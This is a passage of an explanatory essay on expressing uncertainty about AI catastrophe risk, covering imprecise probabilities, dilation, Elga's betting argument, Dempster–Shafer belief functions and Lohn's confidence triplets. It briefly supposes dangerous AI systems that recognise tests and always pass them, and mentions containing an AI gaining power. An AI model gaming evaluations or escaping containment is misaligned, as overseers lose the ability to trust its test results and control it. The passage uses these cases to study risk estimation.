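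Bates similarly recommends that funders prepare separate strategies for high-risk and low-risk worlds and spend much more on finding out which one we are in. In the simulations, the most informative question about loss of control was whether people could contain an AI system that had begun to gain power. This is a plausible research priority on other grounds, but the survey gives it only modest support. Containment was also the step on which the experts differed most from respondents as a whole, so it may have ranked first because people disagree about it most, rather than because answering it would reveal most about the risk.

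## Using ranges of probability

Bates's simulations needed a weight for every value an input might take. An estimator who can't justify any weights can give a range without them. Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability.

### A set of probabilities without weights

A person with precise credences has one probability function, which assigns a single number to every event, while a person with imprecise credences has a set of such functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise opinion about everything, but the person holds only the views on which all the members agree. If some members think rain is more likely than snow and others think the reverse, the person has no opinion about which is more likely. When new evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' rule.

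The lower probability of an event is the lowest probability that any member of the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the highest. If P(doom) runs from 1% to 30%, the probability of survival runs from 70% to 99%. A person with this range would pay up to $1 for a ticket worth $100 if doom happens, and would sell such a ticket only for $30 or more. At prices in between they may decline to trade, whereas the highest buying price and lowest selling price would be the same for someone with a precise credence.

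The set contains more information than its two end numbers. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of yellow. But the two add up to 2/3 in every member of the set, so the probability of "black or yellow" is exactly 2/3. The set is also consistent with the usual choices, because a person who compares the lowest chances of winning will prefer red to black (1/3 against 0) and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3).

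A range of this kind differs from a confidence interval. If a coin lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses, a statistician can calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60% for its rate of heads, using a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. An imprecise probability doesn't require a sample, has no confidence level, and doesn't imply that one number in the range is the true one.

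It also differs from a distribution over probabilities, which always has a mean. If every value between 1% and 30% is equally likely, the mean is 15.5%. If each doubling of the risk gets equal weight, so that 1% to 2% is as likely as 10% to 20%, the mean is about 8.5%. Someone who gives the bare range accepts neither figure, because nothing in their evidence favours one set of weights over the other. (Evidence theory has its own pair of numbers, Belief and Plausibility, which it builds from weights of evidence.)

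### Carrying a range through a linear model

Suppose each of four safety layers fails with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, given that the earlier ones have failed. The product is lowest when every input is lowest and highest when every input is highest:

0.5⁴ = 0.0625 ≤ P(doom) ≤ 0.9⁴ = 0.6561

These are the moderate optimist's and the pessimist's estimates in Cappelen and colleagues' model. The highest value for each layer is 1.8 times the lowest, but the highest product of the layers' values is 10.5 times the lowest. Dung's two bounds also produce a range, but from incomplete lists of scenarios rather than uncertain inputs.

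The ends of this range would look unlikely in a simulation that drew each input independently. If a computer drew the inputs uniformly between 0.5 and 0.9, all four would exceed 0.85 in only one of every 4,096 trials, on average. The high end is much more likely if one mistaken belief could make all four inputs too low.

Better evidence about one layer narrows the range only modestly. If research showed that alignment fails with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, P(doom) would still range from 7.5% to 51%. Similar progress on every layer would narrow the range much more, since four inputs between 0.65 and 0.75 give a P(doom) of 18% to 32%.

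Evidence about how the layers are connected can also narrow the range of P(doom), even if each input stays just as uncertain. Suppose effort spent on a ban always comes at the expense of oversight, so their two failure probabilities add up to 1.4. Their product then lies between 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and P(doom) lies between 11% and 40%.

Taking the midpoint adds no evidence, and there is more than one midpoint to choose from. The middle of the final range is 36%, while multiplying the midpoints of the four layers gives 0.7⁴, or 24%. Adding a fifth layer with the same range lowers both ends, to 3.1% and 59%, but increases the ratio between them to 19.

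The range can also be too narrow. It depends on conditional probabilities, and an estimator may know only how often each layer fails overall. For two layers X and Y, the laws of probability then guarantee only that:

max(0, P(X) + P(Y) − 1) ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ min(P(X), P(Y))

If each of two layers fails 70% of the time, both fail between 40% and 70% of the time. With four layers whose overall failure rates are each between 50% and 90%, P(doom) could be anything from 0 to 90%. If the chance of surviving in some unlisted way could be anything from 0 to 100%, the bottom of the original range also falls from 6.25% to zero.

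### The case for ranges

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. There are no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to use in estimating the probability that the next object is toothpaste, so 54% seems no better supported than 18%. Elga opposes ranges, but he offers this as a case where a range such as 10% to 80% is tempting.

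The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley all defend ranges for such cases. Levi wrote that declining to give a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that any number would be arbitrary given the evidence. He distinguished this from having a definite credence that one can't put into words. None of the three thinks the difficulty comes from a lack of computing power or self-knowledge.

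Joyce starts by distinguishing the balance of evidence (how far it favours one side) from its weight (how much there is). A person with precise credences will probably give heads 50% both for a coin that has landed heads in about half of many tosses and for a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. A person who uses ranges can give heads close to 50% for the tested coin and 0 to 100% for the untested one.

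Defenders of precise credences can reply that the two credences respond differently to evidence. Suppose a person starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Seeing one head raises their credence that the untested coin will land heads next from 50% to 67%, but raises it only to 50.5% for a coin that has already landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses. This captures the weight of evidence, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the tested coin.

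Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that a person with no opinion about a quantity should also have none about its inverse, and that precise credences make this impossible. Suppose a project will take between one and four years. Spreading credence evenly over the possible times gives a one-in-three chance of finishing within two years. But the project could also be described by its speed, which is between a quarter of the work and all of it per year. Spreading credence evenly over the speeds gives a two-in-three chance of the same outcome. Using a set of distributions that includes both avoids having to choose between them.

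Levi also used sets of probabilities to represent disagreement between experts without averaging their views. Suppose one expert thinks each of two safety layers has a one-in-three chance of failing, another says two in three, and both consider the failures independent. Averaging their joint probabilities gives a 27.8% chance that both layers fail. But the averaged chance for each layer is 50%, so independent failures would give 25%. The average therefore contradicts the independence that both experts accept. This objection is weaker than it looks, because someone unsure which expert is right should treat one failure as evidence for the more pessimistic expert, and so consider a second failure more likely.

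Someone who gives a range of 1% to 30% avoids claiming that the evidence supports 9% over 11%. Critics often complain that a range replaces one arbitrary number with two, and they are partly right, since the evidence rarely shows that a range should stop at 30% rather than 32%.

### When learning widens the range

Ranges sometimes get wider after a person learns something, which philosophers call dilation. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, you put the probability of a claim between 10% and 80%. Someone who knows whether the claim is true covers the markings on a fair coin, then writes the correct word, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the other word on the tails side. The coin is tossed and lands with "true" showing.

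Before the toss, the probability of heads was exactly 50%. Now you know the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so the probability of heads is 10% to 80%. If "false" had landed face up, the probability would have been 20% to 90%. You could have known before looking that either result would replace your 50% with a wide range.

White considers this absurd, because a person who knows what they will believe tomorrow should believe it today. Defenders reply that each member of the committee follows this rule. The member who gives the claim 80% will give heads 80% after seeing "true" and 20% after seeing "false", which average to 50%. The two wide ranges look the same even though individual members' opinions can differ between them.

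Dilation could easily occur in AI safety testing. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Safe systems pass a test 90% of the time. Dangerous ones pass 10% of the time if they can't recognise tests, and always pass if they can. If nobody has any idea whether the system can recognise tests, a pass changes the probability that it is safe from 50% to a range of 47–90%, and a failure changes it to a range of 10–100%. The wider ranges are reasonable because the meaning of the result depends on whether the system can recognise tests, which nobody knows. Finding that out would narrow the ranges again.

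Dilation makes the width of a range a poor measure of how little evidence there is, since the testers have more evidence after the test than before. This defect may not be unique to ranges, however. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories.

### When learning changes nothing

A range can also stay the same whatever the evidence, which philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose a forecaster is considering whether AI safety is hard and receives several independent pieces of evidence. Each piece is nine times as likely if AI safety is hard as if it is easy.

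| Starting range | After one piece | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 1% to 99% | 8.3% to 99.9% | 45% to 99.99% | 88% to nearly 100% |
| 1% to 30% | 8.3% to 79% | 45% to 97% | 88% to 99.7% |

A committee member who starts with a probability of 0% or 100% never changes it, and the other members' probabilities end up spread across the whole range in between. For example, a member who starts at 1.2% reaches 10% after one piece of evidence. Removing the extreme members lets the forecaster learn, although a range that starts at 1% to 30% widens before it narrows.

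Removing the extremes isn't always enough. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder considers a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. He proves that if the set contains every opinion whose starting probability of heads lies within some range, that whole range remains possible after any number of tosses, because evidence barely changes some of those opinions. For example, an opinion might start at 80%, with as much weight as if that figure came from 100,000 earlier tosses. The 1,000 real tosses would lower it only to 79.7%.

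Vallinder suggests that learning becomes possible if the set of priors limits the ratio of imagined heads to imagined tails. This can't work, because both numbers can still be enormous. Limiting their total does work. If no prior is worth more than 10 imagined tosses, the range for the probability of heads on the next toss starts at almost 0% to 100% and shrinks to between 49.5% and 50.5% after 990 real tosses, half of them heads.

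But the evidence doesn't determine whether the limit should be 10 tosses or 100,000. Vallinder argues that defenders of ranges therefore face a dilemma. If they admit every opinion compatible with having no evidence, almost all their beliefs will start at 0% to 100% and stay there. If they exclude some, they go beyond the evidence, which is their objection to precise credences. Joyce accepts inertia for the coin, arguing that someone who knows nothing about its bias also doesn't know how to interpret the tosses. Walley treats complete ignorance as a trivial case and recommends starting with slightly less than complete ignorance.

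Walley's approach is more useful for estimating AI risk because it allows forecasters to learn from evidence. If they could never learn, they would have no reason to do research. A usable range still depends on judgement, though it requires less judgement than a point estimate does.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that perfectly rational people always have precise credences. He imagines someone who puts the probability of rain tomorrow at 10% to 80% and cares only about money. She knows she will be offered bet A and then, immediately afterwards, bet B. She learns nothing relevant to the weather between the two offers.

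| Choice | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected gain at 10% | Expected gain at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept A only | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Accept B only | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Accept both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Her committee disagrees about each bet, so it seems she may refuse A and then refuse B. But that leaves her with nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed $5. Someone with a precise credence never makes this mistake, because they would refuse A only if they put the probability of rain at 60% or more, and they would accept B at any probability above 40%.

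Elga considers and rejects several rules that would prevent the mistake. Under one, the bettor acts as if her credence were 45%, the middle of her range. She would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. If the evidence can justify an exact price, there is little reason to deny that it can justify an exact probability.

She could instead narrow her range to 60% to 80% after refusing A, which would lead her to accept B, but refusing a bet isn't evidence about the weather. Or she could adopt a rule against refusing both bets in sequence. She would then have to accept B if she had refused A, but could refuse B if it were the only bet on offer. Elga objects that she cares only about the possible gains and losses from B, which are the same in both cases.

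### Replies to Elga

One decision rule that avoids the mistake is to choose whichever option has the highest expected gain according to the least favourable member of her committee. If she has accepted A, adding B improves this worst case from −$5 to +$5, so she will accept B. If she has refused A, the worst case for B is −$7.50, so she will refuse B too. She foresees that accepting A will lead to a gain of $5 and refusing it will lead to nothing, so she accepts A. Elga (2012) accepts in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that his argument does not work against this rule.

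The rule has its own drawback, because people who follow it will sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose one of them can win $15 if White's coin landed heads but will lose $10 if it landed tails. Before she sees the coin, the bet is worth $2.50 to her. After she sees either word, its worst-case value is negative, so she refuses it. She would therefore pay up to $2.50 not to look before deciding.

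Chandler makes the more basic objection that Elga considers each bet separately when he argues that ranges permit refusing both. A person who knows that B is coming should take it into account when she evaluates A. Chandler also notes that Elga gives no independent argument that refusing both is irrational, and only invites readers to agree. Chandler's reply doesn't defend every version of the theory, because some of the more permissive rules for ranges allow a person to refuse both even when she looks ahead.

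In a July 2026 discussion of Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter proposed treating bets A and B as a single choice among four options, in which accepting both beats refusing both. A reply drafted by an AI model objected that this doesn't explain why someone who has refused A must then accept B. The objection is sound, but it only shows that she needs to stick to a plan. Wanting to avoid throwing money away is an ordinary reason to stick to one, even if Elga thinks a perfectly rational person wouldn't need that reason.

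Other philosophers deny that refusing both is always irrational. In *Credal Dilemmas*, Moss (2014) argues that cases of choice over time support imprecise credences. On her view, as *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) describes it, a person decides by identifying with one precise credence in her set. Someone might refuse A while identifying with a credence of 70% and refuse B while identifying with one of 30%. She has changed her mind between two reasonable opinions, as people do in moral dilemmas.

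Elga's argument shows that people who use ranges of probability need to coordinate their choices, which people with precise credences do automatically. It doesn't show that the evidence about the toothpaste, or about AI, supports a single probability. Even Elga allows that two rational people might respond to the same evidence with different precise credences.

### A forecaster who says "between 1% and 30%"

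A forecaster who says that P(doom) is between 1% and 30% should explain what the range means. It could be an imprecise probability, which is a set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't allow them to narrow. It could also be an interval they are 90% sure contains the figure they would reach after more thought, or the spread of other people's estimates.

If the forecaster does mean an imprecise probability, the range is still enough to make some decisions. For the earlier safety rule, the expected benefit is between 5 and 150 units, so the forecaster should support the safety rule if it costs 1 unit and oppose it if it costs 200. If it costs 10 units, the range isn't enough to decide, and the forecaster needs a further decision rule.

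Elga's bets show the danger of judging policies one at a time. Suppose one policy gains 25 units if AI stays safe and loses 100 if it doesn't, while another loses 15 if AI stays safe and gains 110 if it doesn't. The first is worthwhile only if the risk is below 20%, and the second only if it is above 12%. A government using the forecaster's range might reject each policy separately, although together they gain 10 units whether or not AI stays safe.

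Forecasting tournaments have a different problem with ranges. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their real credence. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a proof that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Organisers therefore can't reward honest ranges as they reward honest single numbers, so it makes sense for them to keep asking for a single number.

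The forecaster can give 8% to a tournament whose rules require a single number to bet with, and still tell a government "between 1% and 30%". The range shows which other numbers the evidence would support equally well. If the government then makes several connected decisions, it should not use 2% for one and 25% for another merely because both fall within the range.

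## Separating evidence from ignorance with belief functions

A range such as "between 1% and 30%" doesn't show how much evidence supports each end. In Dempster–Shafer theory, or evidence theory, an analyst builds the two ends from separate weights of evidence for and against a claim. The statistician Arthur Dempster published the basic idea in 1967, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory in 1976. Pichon's *Introduction to belief functions* (2025) lists risk analysis, medicine, defence and climate change among the theory's applications, and Lohn proposes using it for AI risk.

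### Belief and Plausibility

In ordinary probability, any credence not given to a claim goes to its opposite. Lohn illustrates how belief functions differ with a murder case in which a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard. If she is reliable, he is guilty, but if she isn't, her testimony shows nothing either way. Her evidence therefore gives 80% support to his guilt and none to his innocence, and the remaining 20% is ignorance.

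Belief in a claim is the total weight of the evidence for it, and Plausibility is one minus the weight of the evidence against it. Mustard's guilt has a Belief of 80% and a Plausibility of 100%.

Lohn's partly hidden die shows one star and two blanks, which gives evidence both for and against rolling a star. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one of the six faces is known to have one. Plausibility is 4/6, because two faces are known to be blank and the other four could have stars. The earlier estimate of 1/3, which treats the visible faces as typical, lies between the two. The gap of 3/6 between Belief and Plausibility is the share of faces the observer hasn't seen. If all six were visible, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be equal.

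An analyst can also give weight to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them, which Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, consider the theory's significant innovation. Suppose the evidence about AI has these weights:

| What the evidence supports | Weight |
|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment, without showing which | 20% |
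| Neither | 40% |
| Nothing in particular | 30% |

Extinction has a Belief of 10% and a Plausibility of 60%. Disempowerment has a Belief of zero, because no evidence supports it specifically, and a Plausibility of 50%. The Belief that one or the other will happen is 30%, which is more than the two separate Beliefs combined. Unlike probabilities, Beliefs in mutually exclusive outcomes don't have to sum to the Belief that one of them will happen.

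### Confidence triplets

Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1. The Belief in catastrophe is C, and the Plausibility of catastrophe is C + I. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. A forecaster who says "between 1% and 30%", and means these as Belief and Plausibility, has the triplet [0.01, 0.70, 0.29].

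To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides:

p = C / (C + N)

The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 25%. An expert with the first triplet has no ignorance and puts the Plausibility of catastrophe at 25%, while an expert with the second has almost no evidence and puts it at 99.7%. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell which triplet it came from.

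Lohn also uses triplets to reinterpret the 250-fold gap between the sceptics and the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute exercise. The two groups could have had exactly the same Belief in catastrophe:

| Group | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Worried participants | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

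If these were their real views, the two groups would agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they knew. Lohn shows only that this is mathematically possible. From the reasons the participants gave, he thinks the worried group probably had a higher C and the sceptics a higher N. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, so the groups may have treated ignorance differently too. Nobody asked the participants a question that would have settled this, such as what share of the necessary information they thought they had.

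### Turning a triplet into a probability

Lohn's formula works if the missing evidence would resemble the available evidence, as the 1/3 estimate for the die assumes. That assumption may be reasonable when half the faces are visible. But the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] is like a 1,000-faced die of which the observer has seen one face with a star and three blank faces. The formula gives 25%, but an estimate based on four of 1,000 faces is very weak. If the observer had seen only the star, the triplet would be [0.001, 0, 0.999] and the formula would give 100%.

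The same thing happens with [0.2, 0, 0.8], which Lohn offers as one reading of an expert who is 20% certain of catastrophe. The expert is mostly ignorant, but the formula gives catastrophe a probability of 1 because there is no evidence against it.

Another method splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which always gives the midpoint of Belief and Plausibility. For the original die, this is the 42% that comes from treating star and blank as equally likely on each hidden face. Cobb and Shenoy argue against equal splitting and prefer to divide each outcome's Plausibility by the sum of the Plausibilities.

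| Triplet | Lohn's formula | Equal split | Plausibility method |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 33.3% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 49.9% | 49.95% |
| [0.2, 0, 0.8] | 100% | 60% | 55.6% |
| [0, 0, 1] | Undefined | 50% | 50% |

Equal splitting has the same weakness as Grossi's argument from indifference, because the result depends on how the analyst divides the outcomes. If extinction and disempowerment count as separate outcomes, catastrophe receives two thirds of the ignorance instead of half, and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives a 66.5% probability of catastrophe.

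Equal splitting also raises the estimated probability of catastrophe when the analyst trusts an expert less. Suppose an expert has the triplet [0.2, 0.8, 0], but the analyst considers the expert only 30% reliable. Lohn multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The probability of catastrophe then rises from 20% to 41% under equal splitting, but stays at 20% under Lohn's formula.

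The choice of method also affects what an analyst would conclude about the sceptics and the worried participants. With equal splitting, the two triplets that share a Belief of 0.05% give probabilities of about 25% and 50%, rather than the groups' actual forecasts of 0.1% and 25%. Two other triplets with the same Belief would fit those forecasts: [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499] for the worried group. But the sceptics' ignorance would then be 0.1% instead of 50%, so they would be claiming to know almost everything relevant.

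### Combining two experts

Lohn considers two hypothetical experts, A and B, who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined estimate depends mostly on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80%.

If the remainder is ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Catastrophe has no support only if both experts' evidence is unreliable, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The combined Belief is therefore 0.32, higher than either expert's own. Plausibility is 1 because neither expert has evidence against catastrophe.

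If the remainder is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and the experts partly contradict each other. The analyst multiplies their weights for each pair of outcomes:

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03 (agreement) | 0.12 (conflict) |
| **A: no catastrophe (0.85)** | 0.17 (conflict) | 0.68 (agreement) |

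The total conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and rescales the other weights to add up to 1. Belief in catastrophe is then 0.03 / 0.71, or about 0.042. Plausibility is the same, because there is no ignorance. Under a rule from the computer scientist Ronald Yager, the analyst adds the conflict to ignorance instead. The combined triplet is then [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

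Dempster's rule and Yager's rule treat contradictions differently. Dempster's rule discards them, which is right when they cannot really occur. In Shafer's standard example, a set of coded messages comes from a single consistent source. If two guesses about the codes produce contradictory messages, at least one guess is wrong and the analyst can discard the combination. But experts on AI can contradict each other because one of them doesn't understand the subject, and discarding the conflict then hides that fact. Lohn suggests Yager's rule may suit such cases better.

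Dempster's answer of 4.2% is far below both experts' figures because it treats their estimates as two separate pieces of evidence against catastrophe. Lohn notes that Bayes' theorem gives the same number. But it does so only if the experts started from a probability of 50%, so that both 15% and 20% reflect evidence against catastrophe. If they had started from 10%, each would have found evidence for catastrophe, and combining that evidence would give 28%.

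Yager's rule has a different drawback, because its result depends on the order in which experts are combined. Suppose a third expert has the triplet [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Adding this expert to the combined triplet for A and B gives a Belief of 6.4%, while combining all three at once gives 0.6%. Sentz and Ferson explain that Yager's solution is to keep the conflict separate until every expert is included, and only then count it as ignorance.

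The choice of rule matters less when the experts start with a lot of ignorance. If A and B are only 30% reliable, their triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], and the conflict falls from 0.29 to 0.026. Belief is then 0.078 under Dempster's rule and 0.076 under Yager's, and Plausibility is 0.58 and 0.59 respectively.

### When experts count as independent

Both rules assume that the experts are independent, meaning that they have separate evidence, not just that they work separately. If ten experts each have a Belief of 15% and are otherwise ignorant, the combined Belief is 80%. If all ten got their 15% from the same article, the combined Belief should still be 15%.

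Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same material and interpreted it differently. The analyst takes the geometric mean of the experts' values for each weight, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. For the two experts who are 30% reliable, this gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between their individual views. When there is no ignorance, logarithmic pooling is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds, so the original 15% and 20% combine to 17.4%, compared with 4.2% under Dempster's rule.

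AI researchers share many papers, test results and arguments, so few pairs of experts are fully independent, but most don't work from identical evidence either. Sentz and Ferson call how to establish independence an important philosophical question, and Daniel lists independence, along with reliability and conflict, among the parts of the theory that are often misunderstood.

### Zadeh's doctors

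The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave the best-known counterexample to Dempster's rule. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, so Dempster's rule discards the other 99.99% of the combined weight as conflict. This makes the tumour certain, although both doctors consider it very unlikely.

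The same thing could happen with AI. If one expert gives 99% to an AI takeover and 1% to a war over AI, while another gives 99% to a safe outcome and 1% to such a war, the combined result under the rule gives 100% to the war.

Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of only 0.01% and assigns the other 99.99% to ignorance. This is more cautious, but it discards almost everything the doctors said. An analyst can get a more sensible answer from Dempster's rule by first allowing for the doctors' fallibility. If each is 95% reliable, meningitis and concussion each get a Belief of about 48%, and the tumour gets about 1%. The absurd conclusion came from assuming that each doctor had completely ruled out the other's diagnosis. In *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, Wilson (2013) finds most criticisms of the rule unconvincing and thinks Shafer convincingly answered Zadeh's.

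Zadeh also doubted that every pair of sources can be combined. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) models two sources that describe the same population, which an analyst may combine only if they need not contradict each other about any member. Suppose A and B each label the same 100 possible futures. A labels 15 as catastrophes, B labels 20, and both label the rest as safe. They must disagree about at least five futures, so this standard rules out the calculation that gave 4.2%. If they instead leave the rest unlabelled, to represent ignorance, they need not contradict each other about any future, and the Belief of 0.32 is allowed.

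This test seems too strict, since two people with different evidence will usually reach different probabilities. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 2013) offers another model, based on conditional weights, in which Zadeh's objection doesn't affect the use of Dempster's rule.

### Pearl's criticisms

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made a more basic objection in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). He argued that Belief in a claim is the probability that the evidence proves the claim, which can differ greatly from the probability that the claim is true.

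In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter doesn't know, so he tosses a fair coin and guesses ham on heads and turkey on tails. Paul has a 50% chance of winning, but Belief that he will win is zero, because neither result of the toss would prove Peter's guess right. If Paul learns that the sandwich is ham, Belief rises to 50%, because heads would now guarantee a win. Learning that it is turkey would also raise Belief to 50%. A person who made decisions using Belief alone might therefore pay to find out what was in the sandwich, even though the answer can't affect Paul's chances.

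Dempster's rule can also remove ignorance without good reason. In one example, one of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3, and the jailer names the second as innocent. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would have chosen. The probability that the first prisoner is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2, and a set of probabilities would dilate from exactly 1/3 to that full range. Dempster's rule instead gives a Belief and a Plausibility of exactly 1/2, as if it were known how the jailer chooses.

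Pearl's third criticism concerns conditional statements, which make up linear risk models. In an AI version of his example, the chance of catastrophe is 90% if making AI safe is hard and 70% if it is easy, and nobody knows which it is. The overall chance must be at least 70%. But analysts who use belief functions usually encode each conditional statement as a separate piece of evidence. Both pieces must then be reliable to prove that a catastrophe will happen, so Belief is only 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Analysts can still multiply Beliefs along a single chain of steps, but the problem arises when they have to average over the hard and easy cases.

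Lohn quotes Pearl, who calls belief functions "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Pearl adds that the available methods of combining evidence cannot use this richness, and that likelihoods are a simpler alternative. A likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true. An analyst converts a triplet by dividing the Plausibility of catastrophe by the Plausibility of no catastrophe, then multiplying the starting odds by the result.

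For the two experts whose remainders are ignorance, the combined triplet is [0.32, 0, 0.68] and the ratio is 1 / 0.68, or about 1.5. Someone who began at 3%, the median expert's forecast in the 2022 tournament, would move to about 4.4%. Lohn's formula gives a probability of 100% for the same triplet. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would leave the 3% almost unchanged because it is nearly all ignorance.

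This also casts doubt on a footnote in which Lohn says that ignorance is effectively a starting probability of 50%. If an analyst starts at 50% and combines that with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] by Dempster's rule, the result is 49.95%, not the 25% that Lohn's formula gives. A triplet describes how far some evidence should move a person, but the final probability also depends on a starting probability that the triplet doesn't contain.

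### Possibility theory and probability boxes

Lohn mentions belief functions as one of several alternatives to ordinary probability. In possibility theory, which Zadeh introduced in 1978, the possibility that at least one of several outcomes happens is the highest of their possibilities, whereas the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up. At least one of all the outcomes considered must be fully possible. An analyst could say, for example, that a safe future is fully possible and a catastrophe is 0.3 possible, which corresponds to the triplet [0, 0.7, 0.3]. But possibility theory can't represent [0.25, 0.75, 0] or any other triplet with evidence on both sides. It suits evidence that progressively narrows down an answer, but the evidence about AI catastrophe is too conflicting.

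A probability box is more useful for quantities such as dates or numbers of deaths. The analyst draws two curves, which give the lowest and highest probability that the quantity is below each value. For example, the analyst might put the chance that a dangerous AI capability arrives by 2030 between 20% and 60%, and the chance that it arrives by 2040 between 50% and 90%. The analyst then doesn't have to choose a precise distribution, which a Monte Carlo simulation normally requires. For a single yes-or-no event such as extinction, the box is a range of probability.

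### Asking for evidence and ignorance

Lohn admits that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to elicit as probability, since all three attempt to "quantify the unknowable". Experts could be worse at estimating them, because analysts have more practice with probabilities. They could also be better, if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true. Lohn says his main reason for moving beyond probability is to understand and communicate risk better, rather than to improve accuracy. He also accepts that having several combination rules with such different results is an important shortcoming.

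Ignorance is especially hard to measure. Someone observing the die knows that three of its six faces are hidden, but nobody knows how much evidence about AI would settle the question. An expert who claims to have 10% of the necessary information is guessing both how much is necessary and what share they have, much as an estimator has to guess the size of a catch-all hypothesis.

Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Even if nobody combines the answers mathematically, they could show whether two experts who both say 25% have similar reasons. Lohn's alternative wording, "How certain are you?", would be less useful if experts took it as another request for a probability.

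Lohn expects that high ignorance may produce alarmingly large Plausibilities and lead to more aggressive policies. But a large Plausibility can mean only that little is known. For the expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7% and the Plausibility of avoiding it is 99.9%. Reporting only the first number would be more misleading than reporting a P(doom) of 25%.

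When the brief appeared in May 2026, Lohn had not seen anyone else apply Belief and Plausibility to AI risk. However, he reports that researchers behind the Forecasting Research Institute exercise had called for giving more weight to alternative frameworks, including these. By December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to the brief or applied his triplets to real forecasts in published work.

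## Choosing a policy without a settled probability

A government can act without settling P(doom) if one policy does well at every probability it takes seriously. Otherwise, it needs a rule for choosing a policy, and different sensible rules can lead to different choices.

### Expected value, worst cases and regret

The earlier safety rule halves the probability p of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 1,000 units. If the rule costs 10 units, the expected loss is 1,000p without it and 500p + 10 with it. As before, someone who has a single probability and minimises expected loss adopts the rule if p is above 2%.

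Suppose the government can say only that p is between 0.1% and 25%. It could judge each option by its worst case, the highest expected loss in that range. Or it could choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret at a given probability is the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the best option at that probability.

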